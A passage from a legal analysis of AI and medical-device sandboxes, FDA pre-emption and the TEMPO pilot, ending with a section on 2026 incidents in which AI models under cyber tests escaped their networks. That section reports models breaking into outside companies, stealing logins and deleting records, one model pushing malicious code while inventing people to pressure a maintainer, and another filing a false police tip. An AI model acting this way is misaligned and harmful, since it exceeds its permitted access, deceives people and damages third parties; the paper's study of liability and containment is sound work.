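There is little evidence on either criticism, because most national sandboxes are new or have not opened. Spain moved first, creating an AI sandbox by royal decree in 2023, before the EU had adopted the Act. In 2025 it admitted 12 high-risk systems, mainly to work out how companies could meet the coming requirements. In Germany, two federal authorities and the state of Hesse ran a pilot to test the conditions for a sandbox, according to the final report of the Hessian Ministry for Digitalisation and Innovation (2026). No court appears to have applied the rules on damage to any of these projects.

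So far the sandboxes look more like supervised legal advice than live trials. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator that took part in the pilot, describes officials examining "new and complex legal questions from businesses" before a product goes on sale. Tests on real people are optional. If that pattern continues, people will rarely be injured in sandboxes, and most of the physical risk will come from tests under Articles 60 and 60a, where companies have no immunity from fines.

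Governments want sandboxes outside AI to go further than those under the AI Act. The Commission proposed common principles for all regulatory sandboxes in September 2026, and member states agreed to them on 4 December. According to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026), these sandboxes can include temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements. Such exemptions are closer to the American waivers than to the AI Act's immunity from fines. The principles do not bind member states, but Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees them as "a quiet attempt at bottom-up regulatory simplification".

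The postponement of the high-risk duties may reduce demand for the AI sandboxes. Until December 2027, a company can sell a system for hiring or credit decisions without meeting those duties. If it sells the first unit before the deadline, it can go on selling the same model afterwards without meeting them, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Public authorities that use such systems have until August 2030 to make them comply. A company with a nearly finished product therefore has a reason to launch early instead of testing under supervision. Its customers would at least have a clearer product liability claim than people injured in a test, because the company would have placed the system on the market.

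## Experimental medical devices in the United States

In Europe, people injured in a test may have a weaker claim than customers. In the United States, federal law may block a patient's lawsuit against the manufacturer of an experimental medical device if the FDA formally reviewed the trial and allowed it. If the FDA only agreed not to enforce its rules, the patient probably keeps the claim. Closer FDA review can therefore reduce what a manufacturer owes injured patients.

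### How the FDA reviews a trial

The manufacturer of a risky new device needs evidence from patients to get FDA authorisation, but normally cannot supply the device to patients without that authorisation. An investigational device exemption lets it collect the evidence first. The application covers earlier tests, the design, the manufacturing process, the trial plan, the risks, the monitoring and the proposed consent form. The FDA can refuse if the risks outweigh the expected benefits to participants and the value of the knowledge, if the science is unsound, or if it has reason to think the device will not work. The trial can begin if the FDA has not objected within 30 days.

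An ethics board, called an institutional review board, must also approve the trial and keep it under review. The manufacturer has ten working days to report unexpected serious harm, and it cannot charge more than its costs. If the device poses no serious risk, the ethics board can approve the trial without an application to the FDA. Many trials of health software probably fall into this category, so the FDA may never see their plans.

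Participants must give informed consent. The FDA forbids any wording in the consent form that waives their legal rights, or appears to, or that releases the manufacturer, doctor or hospital from liability for negligence. Doctronic's attempted disclaimer of malpractice liability would not have been allowed in such a form. But the ban applies only to what participants sign, and federal law can still bar a claim that they did not waive.

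### Why full approval blocks most lawsuits

When Congress created the modern system of device regulation in 1976, it barred states from imposing any device safety requirement "different from, or in addition to" a federal one. This rule clearly covers a state regulation that demands thicker insulation on a pacemaker wire. It less clearly covers a jury's verdict that a manufacturer was negligent not to use thicker insulation, though the verdict puts much the same pressure on the manufacturer.

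The Supreme Court first considered this in Medtronic v. Lohr (1996). Lora Lohr had needed emergency surgery after her pacemaker failed, and she and her husband sued Medtronic over its design, manufacture and warnings. Medtronic had used 510(k), a shortcut for devices substantially equivalent to ones already on the market. The FDA spent an average of 20 hours on a 510(k) application, compared with 1,200 hours for full approval.

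The Court let all the Lohrs' claims go ahead. Justice Stevens wrote that the 510(k) process was "focused on equivalence, not safety", so the FDA had never required Medtronic to use this design. By five votes to four, the Court also held that the general federal rules on manufacturing and labelling did not block the other claims, because they did not concern this pacemaker in particular. But five justices, in separate opinions, thought that a jury's verdict could count as a state requirement. Manufacturers whose devices the FDA had examined more closely could therefore still argue that federal law blocked such claims.

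In 1996 a balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's coronary artery after his doctor inflated it beyond the pressure stated on the label. The FDA had given the catheter full approval. In Riegel v. Medtronic (2008), the Supreme Court ruled by eight votes to one that federal law pre-empted his claims. Justice Scalia reasoned that full approval concerns one specific device, which the manufacturer must then make almost exactly as the FDA approved it. He added that a jury sees the patient a device injured but not those it helped, while the FDA considers both. Justice Ginsburg dissented, arguing that Congress had passed the law to protect patients and had not meant to remove their remedies.

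A patient can still sue if the manufacturer violated FDA requirements and the violation caused the injury. Lawyers call this a "parallel" claim because it holds the manufacturer only to requirements that federal law already imposes. Goodwin's *Medical Device Preemption After Riegel* (2009), a law firm's note, predicted that patients' lawyers would often allege that a manufacturer had departed from its approved process. Patients cannot sue simply because a manufacturer misled the FDA, since the Supreme Court in Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee (2001) left that kind of fraud to the agency.

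Full approval still gives manufacturers strong protection against lawsuits. In November 2025, a magistrate judge in New York recommended dismissing most of a patient's claims over a cochlear implant, according to Faegre Drinker's *NY Federal Court Ruling Strengthens FDA Preemption for Class III Device Manufacturers* (2025).

### Rulings on devices still under investigation

The Supreme Court has not decided whether an investigational exemption also blocks lawsuits. The FDA has reviewed the particular device, as it had in *Riegel*, but has not yet found it safe and effective.

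Early appeals court rulings favoured manufacturers. In *Slater v. Optical Radiation Corp* (1992), the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of an injury suit over an artificial eye lens because the FDA had granted an exemption for it. The Third Circuit ruled the same way in 1994 against another patient who sued the company. She had argued that "requirement" meant only statutes and regulations, not injury law made by judges. The court disagreed and observed that federal rules governed "nearly all facets" of the lens trials.

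Those rulings came before Lohr, so the Sixth Circuit's *Martin v. Telectronics Pacing Systems, Inc.* (1997) is more useful. On 31 March 1992, Ada Martin signed a consent form for an experimental implant that combined a pacemaker and a defibrillator, one of only fifty, and doctors in Ohio implanted it the same day. The Martins said that it malfunctioned, and surgeons replaced it in November. They sued the manufacturer, Telectronics, for defective design and manufacture and inadequate warnings, among other things, and claimed losses of $500,000. In 1995 the Sixth Circuit held that federal law blocked every claim, but the Supreme Court told it to reconsider in light of Lohr.

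The court again held that an investigational exemption could block such claims. Telectronics had told the FDA in detail how it would make, test and monitor this device, and the FDA had weighed the device's own risks and benefits. The FDA had also excused the device from the general manufacturing rules, the kind of federal rule that had been too general to block the Lohrs' claims. The Martins replied that the faulty part was probably an adapter that had come through the 510(k) shortcut, which would have put them in Lora Lohr's position, but the court still ruled against them.

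A patient has a stronger case if the manufacturer broke its own plan. William Chambers received an investigational hip implant in 1985. In 1992 he slipped and the stem broke, which left him with $43,000 in medical bills, chronic pain and a limp. The manufacturer, Osteonics, had told the FDA that the metal would meet a hardness standard and that the company would x-ray every stem and never discard the x-rays. It later admitted throwing them away after about six months, and Chambers's experts found the metal too soft and full of flaws. In *Chambers v. Osteonics Corp* (1997), the Seventh Circuit held that federal law blocked his claims for strict liability and breach of implied warranty, but not his claim for negligent manufacture.

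A Massachusetts judge made the same distinction in 2007 in the case of a man who had received an artificial spinal disc in a clinical trial. According to LexBlog's summary of the ruling, he could sue over alleged departures from the standards in the investigational exemption, but ordinary product liability claims would have failed.

Other courts have allowed ordinary claims. In 1998 the Texas Supreme Court found the courts that had considered the question "evenly divided". The best argument for blocking claims is that a jury should not redesign an experiment after the FDA has reviewed its risks in detail. But the manufacturer writes most of the plan that becomes the federal requirement, and the FDA approves the trial because nobody yet knows how safe the device is. Blocking claims is also hard to reconcile with the consent rules, which barred Martin's form from asking her to give up her right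 to sue, because she largely lost that right by joining the trial.

Parallel claims are hard to prepare because the patient has to identify which part of the plan the manufacturer violated, and the FDA generally keeps applications confidential. Chambers could have the broken stem tested, but a patient harmed by software usually has no physical part to test, and the manufacturer may have updated the program since.

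### The TEMPO pilot

The FDA announced its TEMPO pilot in December 2025 to accompany ACCESS, a ten-year Medicare programme that pays providers for measurable improvements in chronic conditions instead of for each service. A device used in ACCESS normally needs FDA authorisation for that purpose. According to FDA's *Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2025), the agency may agree to enforce neither this requirement nor its rules on investigational exemptions, consent and ethics boards, which normally govern trials before authorisation.

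The device must support clinician-supervised outpatient treatment for listed conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, chronic pain and depression, and must not present a "potential for serious risk". The protection covers only use within ACCESS, so it does not apply if the manufacturer offers the same unauthorised device elsewhere. The FDA plans to accept up to about ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas, and they must be based in the United States so that officials can inspect them. According to the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, an American legal entity with a federal tax number qualifies if it keeps its device records at a registered American facility. This is presumably how Limbic, which has its headquarters in London, could join.

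Candidates may have to show that the device is adequately safe and could reasonably be expected to help, and to supply performance goals, a statistical plan and a plan for limiting risks. Participants collect data from real patients and use it to apply for authorisation. The FDA suggests that they report harm, new risks and progress at intervals such as every six months, which is slower than the ten working days allowed in an investigational trial. The agency can ask an individual company for faster reports but has not set a general deadline.

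The FDA is less flexible about quality control. A candidate can ask to be excused from some of the agency's quality rules, but the FDA generally expects participants to have a compliant quality system. The law firm ArentFox Schiff warns companies in *Staying on TEMPO* not to treat the pilot as permission to loosen their compliance.

Medicare also replaces some of the missing consent rules. According to the law firm Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2*, ACCESS requires enhanced patient consent when a provider uses a TEMPO device. This should warn patients that the device is unauthorised, but it is not obviously a substitute for the FDA's ban on asking patients to waive their legal claims. If the FDA has agreed not to enforce that ban, the main risk for a company that asks for a waiver would be that a state court might not uphold it.

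By late August 2026 the FDA had chosen four participants, according to MedTech Dive, a trade publication. After Dexcom, it added Cadence, which helps manage high blood pressure, SonderMind, which offers an app for anxiety and depression, and Limbic. Limbic provides cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured talking treatment, through phone calls with an AI voice agent. The FDA has room for about forty participants. Vaidya (2026) reported in *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027* that Medicare will extend ACCESS to lung disease, substance use disorder and quitting tobacco. The FDA would have to widen its own list before TEMPO could cover devices for those conditions.

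Limbic does not have authorisation, but its chief executive told Fierce Healthcare, for *Limbic selected to FDA pilot*, that it had submitted over 100 pages of evidence, including nine peer-reviewed studies. *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026), by David Giese, a consultant who helps companies through FDA review, describes one of Limbic's published studies. The study randomly assigned 227 volunteers to a single session with a human therapist, a general-purpose AI model, or the same model inside Limbic's safety and reasoning software. Clinicians who did not know which was which scored Limbic's version highest. But the volunteers had reported no risk of harming themselves, and one session cannot show whether patients get better.

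In the same research, a component that detects signs of suicide risk or abuse scored 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the share of risky messages it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. If the two shares were equal, it would miss about 31% of risky messages. That is not the failure rate of the whole service, because Limbic excludes people with suicidal thoughts and has clinicians supervise every patient.

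### Enforcement discretion outside the pilot

TEMPO is one of several cases in which the FDA has held back from regulating health software. In 2020, because of the pandemic, it temporarily stopped enforcing the 510(k) requirement for some digital treatments for psychiatric disorders. It also does not intend to examine low-risk products that only promote general wellness. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that the agency had loosened this wellness exemption.

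Small changes to a product can determine whether it qualifies for the wellness exemption. In 2025 the FDA warned Whoop, a fitness band maker, that its blood pressure feature needed authorisation. The agency dropped the matter in June 2026 after Whoop changed the feature to meet the requirements for wellness devices (Reuter, 2026, *FDA drops Whoop warning letter over blood pressure feature*).

The FDA Law Blog's *You Better Move Fast* (2025) found TEMPO hard to reconcile with the agency's earlier insistence on clearance for blood pressure products. The FDA can fairly answer that a TEMPO company submits evidence, reports data and works under a clinician's supervision, whereas Whoop sold its feature directly to the public. But the strength of that answer depends on how closely the FDA reads what companies send it.

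### Whether forbearance leaves patients freer to sue

| Route | What the FDA examines | Effect on claims against the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Full approval | Safety and effectiveness of the device | Blocks most, except claims that the manufacturer broke federal requirements |
| 510(k) clearance | Mainly similarity to an existing device | Usually none |
| Investigational exemption | Risks, benefits and the plan for one trial | Courts disagree; some allow only claims that the manufacturer broke its plan |
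| TEMPO | Evidence of adequate safety and likely benefit | Probably none, but no court appears to have ruled |

Pre-emption depends on a federal requirement that conflicts with the verdict, and the FDA does not create one by stating that it does not intend to enforce a requirement. A participant might argue that the conditions it accepted, such as cautions on the label or a plan for limiting risks, are requirements specific to its device. This argument seems weak because the FDA presents the conditions as the circumstances in which it will refrain from enforcement, and it has not yet evaluated whether the devices are effective.

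The lack of FDA authorisation may not help a patient's claim much. In Talley v. Danek Medical (1999), a federal appeals court refused to treat the lack of FDA approval as negligence per se. It compared the approval requirement to a licence, which does not specify how to make a safe product. Most TEMPO patients would therefore have to prove ordinary negligence, though federal law would not bar their claims.

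In a hypothetical case, a 70-year-old man has weekly phone sessions with an AI therapist. He says his family will not have to look after him much longer. The software does not flag the remark, his clinician does not read the transcript for nine days, and he survives a suicide attempt with lasting injuries.

If the FDA had approved the trial under an investigational exemption and a patient argued in the Sixth Circuit that the software should have been more sensitive, the company would reply that the FDA had reviewed its alarm settings and that a jury could not demand different ones. The patient would need to show that the company had broken a commitment, such as a promise that clinicians would read every transcript within two days. Under TEMPO, the patient could argue that the alarm was badly designed, though probably in negligence rather than product liability.

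His claim against the clinician would be much the same in both cases, because the federal bar applies to requirements for devices, not to how doctors and therapists treat patients. Limbic has set up its own medical group for ACCESS, so its patients may also be able to sue the company over a clinician's malpractice.

The two permissions do differ in law, but few products may be in a position where the difference matters. Pre-emption is strongest for implants and other high-risk devices, which cannot join TEMPO. The FDA expects many TEMPO companies to apply for 510(k) clearance, which, after Lohr, would not normally protect them from lawsuits. If a company instead ran an ordinary trial of low-risk software, an ethics board could approve it without the FDA, so the company would have no FDA review to rely on.

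### What each kind of permission does to care

The case for blocking lawsuits is that the FDA has already set the level of care, and patients can still sue a manufacturer that falls below it. Suppose the approved plan for the start-up that sorts patients' messages requires nurses to recheck a sample. The start-up will keep the nurses to avoid liability, as it would under ordinary negligence law, provided that patients can discover and prove a breach.

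The weakness appears when the plan turns out to be wrong. Suppose the company learns during the trial that a serious fault would cause $100 million of harm, ten times its estimate. Rechecking nearly every message would now be best, at a total cost of $850,000 compared with $1.1 million for a sample. A company that had to pay for the harm would make the change, but one that is immune as long as it follows the plan saves $150,000 by keeping to it. The FDA could order a change or withdraw the exemption, but only if it learned of the danger in time. In Shavell's model, it is better to have both regulation and lawsuits in this situation.

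Under TEMPO, protecting patients depends more on lawsuits, which may be inadequate. Depression often gets worse without any mistake by a therapist, so a patient would struggle to show that the software caused the decline. Some patients would not want to describe their illness in court. By Shavell's reasoning, these are poor conditions for relaxing a rule. The FDA limits potential harm by excluding devices with a potential for serious risk, but for a therapy service, this protection depends heavily on screening out the most vulnerable patients.

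Medicare's payments give TEMPO companies another reason to take care, even if no one sues. ACCESS ties payment to patients' results, publishes those results and can expel providers that fall short. This rewards treatments that work for most people but does little to prevent rare but severe harm. If a company earned $200 for each patient who improved, a fault that caused one patient $1 million of harm would reduce its payments by only $200.

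Participants also need good data to win authorisation, which gives them a reason to make the device work but also to describe bad events too favourably. The FDA depends on companies for most of what it knows, so it could face the problem that California had with Cruise. In an August 2026 discussion paper, the agency asked whether it should accept more uncertainty about generative AI devices before they reach the market and rely more on monitoring afterwards. The paper drew more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, told MedTech Dive that she expected the FDA to end up "heavily relying on the companies themselves to provide updates".

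## AI models that entered real systems during tests in 2026

Between July and October 2026, several AI developers and a British government institute disclosed that models under test had acted on outside computer systems whose owners did not know about the tests. In TEMPO, by contrast, the FDA knows which companies have joined, and Medicare expects providers to get patients' consent before using an unauthorised device. No regulator had promised forbearance for the tests disclosed in 2026, so responsibility for these incidents depends on ordinary law.

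### What the testers reported

Before releasing a new model, developers measure how well it can hack, usually by switching off its safety filters and giving it a security puzzle on a sealed network. In July, OpenAI's models got out of such a network and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *AI Gone Rogue*, a law firm's note for clients (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), reports that Hugging Face announced the break-in several days before OpenAI identified its own models as the cause.

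Anthropic searched the records of about 141,000 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three break-ins during tests that a contractor, Irregular, had built. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left them connected.

Meta blamed a similar misconfiguration for a break-in at another company, according to Tucker (2026) in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test in May, but the hacks became public only in September (Uren, 2026, *Bring On the AI Lawsuits*).

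| Tester | When the models acted | Harm reported | When the tester disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July | Break-in at Hugging Face | 21 July |
| Anthropic, with Irregular | January onwards, in four incidents | Break-ins, stolen login details, copied and deleted records | 30 July for three incidents, 9 September for the fourth |
| Google | May | Break-ins at three companies | September |
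| UK AI Security Institute | 25–28 July | None found | 4 August |
| Anthropic | 18 July | False tip to Philadelphia police | 7 October to the police, 9 October to the public |

The most serious of the Anthropic break-ins exposed a company's login details and several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic said in September that the model had also deleted records. In another case, malware from a test ran on 15 outside computers, and the model used what it collected to enter a security company's systems.

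Anthropic told its victims within four days of starting the search and published its findings three days later. But one of the incidents dated from April, and the first search missed another from January. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach by the end of July had noticed anything.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for the British government. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a security exercise. In ten of those runs, models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of the 19. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm. It shut down the runs within an hour of its first alert.

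In the Philadelphia incident, which did not come from a security test, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks on randomly chosen webpages and carry them out, according to Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*. One page was on a police site about unsolved murders, and the model wrote on the site's form that it might have information. Anthropic told the police 81 days later, based on the date given in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Police officials met Anthropic's representatives after learning of the tip, according to *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026).

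### How these tests differ from sandbox trials

A developer can permit its model to attack the developer's own machines, but not anyone else's. AISI is a public body, but it does not enforce the hacking laws and had no power to suspend them. The people affected had not agreed to anything, unlike Doctronic's patients, who chose to use its service, and participants in a European test, who have to sign a consent form.

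In that respect the owners of the hacked systems resemble Elaine Herzberg, but they had even less protection. A pedestrian who survives a crash can usually see what hit her, whereas a hacked company may not notice the intruder or may not know whose it is. These tests had none of the safeguards that regulators attach to trials, such as a registered plan, a named contact, insurance and deadlines for reporting accidents. No one had granted permission for them, so officials had none to withdraw.

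Most of these tests were also not meant to be live trials. Anthropic's became live because of a mistake in the set-up. AISI had deliberately left internet access on so that the models could download tools, but it had not expected them to use that access against real people.

### Why the hacking laws fit badly

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, the main American hacking law, broadly prohibits intentional access to a computer without authorisation. Johnson (2026) reports in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that prosecutors must also be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. No one at these companies appears to have told a model to enter a real organisation's systems.

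Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the accounts of the Hugging Face break-in, they would "read like a criminal indictment". The comparison shows how serious the conduct was, but it skips the legal difficulty. An employee has intentions, which the law can often attribute to the employer. Before attributing an AI agent's intentions to OpenAI in the same way, a court would have to decide that software can have intentions in the same sense.

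In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled in a case about an AI shopping assistant made by Perplexity that visited Amazon for its users. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court held that the user, not Perplexity, had probably accessed Amazon's computers. ZwillGen, another law firm, reports that the court called the assistant "a tool, not a person".

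The ruling protects developers when a customer gives the instructions. But during a test the developer or AISI is the user, so the ruling might help a prosecutor show who accessed the computer. It would not help prove intent, because someone who uses a tool intends to access only the computers they mean it to reach.

Cohen and colleagues think the recklessness provision of the CFAA offers a way around this. It covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". They argue that switching off a model's safeguards while leaving it connected to the outside world could be reckless. But on the ordinary reading, recklessness is enough only for the damage, and the access must still be intentional.

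They also cite the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program disabled much of the early internet in 1988, and a case in which a software update from the carmaker Porsche caused trouble. Both cases differ from that of a company that believed its test was sealed. Morris had not meant to cause the damage, but he had written his program to enter other people's computers, and Porsche had chosen to send out its update.

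The argument for prosecution gets stronger with each incident. Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer, told Johnson that only the first company could say it did not know its models might do this. This point has some merit, though a company can know that models can break out without knowing that a particular test has an open connection. The argument would be most convincing against a company that left the same connection open after July.

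Other laws have the same gap. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 applies only if a person knows that the access is unauthorised. Pennsylvania's offence of giving the police a false report requires the person to know that it is false, and nobody at Anthropic knew about the Philadelphia tip when the model sent it.

### What a negligence claim would need

Negligence does not require intent, but a hacked company would have to show that the tester should have foreseen the harm and that the law compensates the kind of loss it suffered. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* notes that more frequent break-ins would make it easier to argue that the harm was foreseeable. Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, told Tucker that the companies might be like a tiger owner who left the cage unlocked. The comparison may go further than he meant, because American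 courts usually hold owners of wild animals strictly liable, even when they were not negligent.

Anthropic's reports contain much of the evidence of carelessness. The company wrote that it and Irregular could have checked every internet connection before the tests, monitored the tests as they ran and read the records more thoroughly. These precautions seem minor compared with the harm a break-in could do. Anthropic also found that clearer signs that its surroundings were real did not meaningfully change Mythos 5's behaviour unless the evidence was unambiguous. A company that relied on written instructions to contain a model would therefore have a weak defence.

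Irregular, the contractor that built the tests, could be liable for its own carelessness, but its involvement only slightly complicates the claim against Anthropic. Companies are often not liable for an independent contractor's mistakes, but a victim could sue both companies because Anthropic chose to run the tests, supplied the models without their usual safeguards and could have checked the connection. Their contract would probably determine how they split any damages, which matters to a victim only if one of them cannot pay.

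Proving a loss that negligence law covers is harder. Many American states do not allow negligence claims for financial losses, such as the cost of investigating a break-in, unless someone was hurt or property was damaged. Courts disagree about whether deleting records counts as property damage. The CFAA allows victims to recover the cost of responding to a break-in, but only if they prove a violation, which again raises the problem of intent.

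A victim of the AISI test might also sue the developer that supplied the model. The developers had allowed AISI to turn off their filters, as they do for trusted testers. The maintainer could argue that Anthropic should have warned AISI how Mythos 5 might behave, or set conditions on internet access. Anthropic could answer that its own checks before release had not revealed the problem, as its September report says, but this would raise the question of whether the checks were good enough. Anthropic has since set requirements for outside testers that run its unreleased models without safeguards.

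### Claims against a public tester

AISI is part of the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*). The government has no general immunity at home. Since the Crown Proceedings Act 1947, people in Britain have been able to sue it for its employees' negligence much as they would sue a private employer.

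AISI's report would help prove fault. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and conceded that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". It also had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. The case for fault is stronger against AISI than against Anthropic because AISI chose the open connection. But the maintainer seems to have lost only time, and English courts rarely award negligence damages for that.

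An American claimant would have more trouble. Under the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976, foreign governments are immune from most lawsuits in American courts. An exception covers some injuries and property damage in the United States, but it excludes claims based on deceit, and several courts have held that the entire wrong must take place in the country. In Doe v. Federal Democratic Republic of Ethiopia (2017), a federal appeals court dismissed a Maryland man's claim that Ethiopia had infected his computer with spyware, because part of the alleged wrong had happened abroad. If AISI set up its test in Britain, the same reasoning would probably protect it, so the claimant would have to sue in Britain.

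People can sue the American government for many kinds of negligence by its employees, but not for decisions that involve a policy judgement. If an American agency had run the test, it could have argued that allowing internet access was such a decision because it had weighed realism against risk. An accidental misconfiguration would be harder to defend, so the agency could be more exposed to lawsuits over a risk it had overlooked than over one it had chosen to take.

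### Lawsuits, charges and fines by December 2026

The first lawsuit came from the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which no model had hacked. In a complaint dated 29 September, it accused OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law in the Hugging Face incident. The group wants a court order to stop OpenAI's models from hacking again, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

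Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains the nonprofit's legal argument. California's computer crime law covers anyone who knowingly accesses a computer without permission or "causes" it to be accessed. Since January 2026, California has also barred defendants from arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously. This removes one of OpenAI's most obvious defences, but the nonprofit still has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. The rule also refers to harm "to the plaintiff", and the injured party was Hugging Face, not the nonprofit.

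In November, four nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen, prepared a broader complaint against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The published copy of Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) has no case number, so it is unclear whether the court has accepted it. The groups allege that companies were investigating thousands of such incidents, including unauthorised access to an Australian government health database. They ask for a court order, not damages. California's unfair competition law lets private plaintiffs sue only if they have lost money or property themselves, which may be difficult for campaign groups to show.

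No hacked organisation appears to have sued. Some may have settled privately, decided that a lawsuit would cost more than it could recover, or preferred not to publicise a weak password. Under Shavell's model, public enforcement is preferable when victims are unlikely to sue.

By mid-October no prosecutor had brought charges over the incidents, although California's attorney general had opened an inquiry into OpenAI, according to *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026). No charge or fine appears to have followed by early December.

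In June, President Trump ordered prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but in September the FBI's director, Kash Patel, suggested to Congress that the bureau would concentrate on people who build models to commit crimes. If prosecutors follow Patel's approach and the CFAA does cover some careless testing, the companies will have received a kind of forbearance without applying for it or accepting any conditions. Like most announced enforcement discretion, this forbearance would not be binding.

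### Proposals for new liability

In late September, several senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models. They argued that liability would give companies more reason to prevent such attacks, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told a House committee on 15 September that AI companies should be liable for what they build and should not get the exemptions they were asking for.

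Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill to extend the CFAA to "AI agent operators". Leonard Bailey, who once led a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, doubts this would help, because the CFAA is meant to apply the same way to every technology. Adding a new kind of defendant would achieve little if prosecutors still had to prove that the defendant intended the break-in.

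A fairer objection to criminal liability without intent is that it could punish people for running safety tests. Developers and AISI switch off a model's filters to find out what it can do before its release, and the public gets most of the benefit of these tests. Schwartzstein and Shleifer's argument applies here, since a company that bears the full cost of accidents but gets only part of the benefit may test too little. Still, poor containment caused the incidents, and a law could punish that without making testing itself legally risky. For example, Congress could make it an offence to run such a test without checking that the network was sealed.

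Two House bills would regulate companies' precautions directly. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have the federal standards institute publish guidance on securing AI agents, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). Courts could use the guidance as evidence of reasonable care. The Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut down or suspend their models, Rep. Lieu's office says. This requirement would have done little for Anthropic's victims, since nobody at Anthropic knew there was anything to shut down. Like the SANDBOX Act, these bills will lapse in early January unless Congress passes them.

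In Europe, the break-ins have revived calls for a law like the liability directive that the Commission withdrew. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviews Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who supports such a law. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, argues that the AI Act is enough. Since August, the Commission has had the power to question and fine developers of general-purpose models, and it has reportedly asked OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta how they comply.

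Virkkunen is right that the Commission can now punish poor safety practices, but a fine does not compensate a hacked company. The new Product Liability Directive would not compensate it either, because the directive covers individuals and excludes property used only for business. A hacked European company would therefore depend on national law. Governments show little sign of being closer to agreeing on a liability law than they were when the Commission withdrew its proposal.

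### Whether companies would still disclose under harsher penalties

Much of what the public knows about these incidents comes from the companies that caused them. Anthropic's search was voluntary, and without it the two victims that had noticed nothing might never have found out. A harsh penalty could discourage other companies from doing similar searches.

If a break-in carries a $10 million fine and outsiders have a 10% chance of discovering it, a company that reports it pays $10 million, while one that hides it expects to pay $1 million. Raising the fine to $50 million increases the expected savings from hiding it from $9 million to $45 million. If the law instead fined companies $10 million for a hidden break-in and $900,000 for a reported one, they would expect to pay less by reporting it. They would also have almost as much reason to prevent break-ins as before, because their expected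 fine would fall only from $1 million to $900,000. Some regulators in other fields already reduce penalties for companies that report themselves.

The real chance of discovery may be higher than 10%. Hugging Face detected its intruder without help, and journalists and employees also reveal things companies want to keep quiet. Disclosure also continued after the first lawsuit, as Anthropic published its report on the Philadelphia tip ten days later. But that lawsuit was against another company and sought no damages, so it was a weak test of whether lawsuits discourage disclosure.

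Penalties could also make disclosures less candid. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It thought the models had mistaken real systems for simulated ones. In September it withdrew that explanation and wrote that the models had disregarded evidence and acted recklessly. A company expecting prosecution would have had good reason not to correct the first account. Its lawyers might also discourage engineers from writing down risks. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision to weaken a safeguard, because the record can rebut a charge of recklessness. But a record showing that managers knew of a danger and ignored it would help the prosecution.

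Disclosure would depend less on goodwill if companies had to report incidents within a fixed time and faced heavier penalties for concealing an incident than for the incident itself. Regulators punished Cruise in roughly this way, but they could do so only because the company already had to report crashes. Damages for victims should not fall when a company reports itself, because victims would then lose money as a result of its disclosure. Criminal liability for individuals is harder to combine with a duty to report, because American law protects individuals, but not companies, from having to incriminate themselves.

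## Schemes that settle in advance who pays

No compensation scheme covered the organisations that AI models hacked in 2026, so any claim would have started with finding the tester and proving fault. For some other kinds of trial, lawmakers or companies have decided in advance who will compensate anyone injured. These schemes differ on whether anyone has to prove fault, and the party that pays first does not always bear the final cost.

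| Trial | Who pays the injured person | Who has to prove what | Who bears the cost in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
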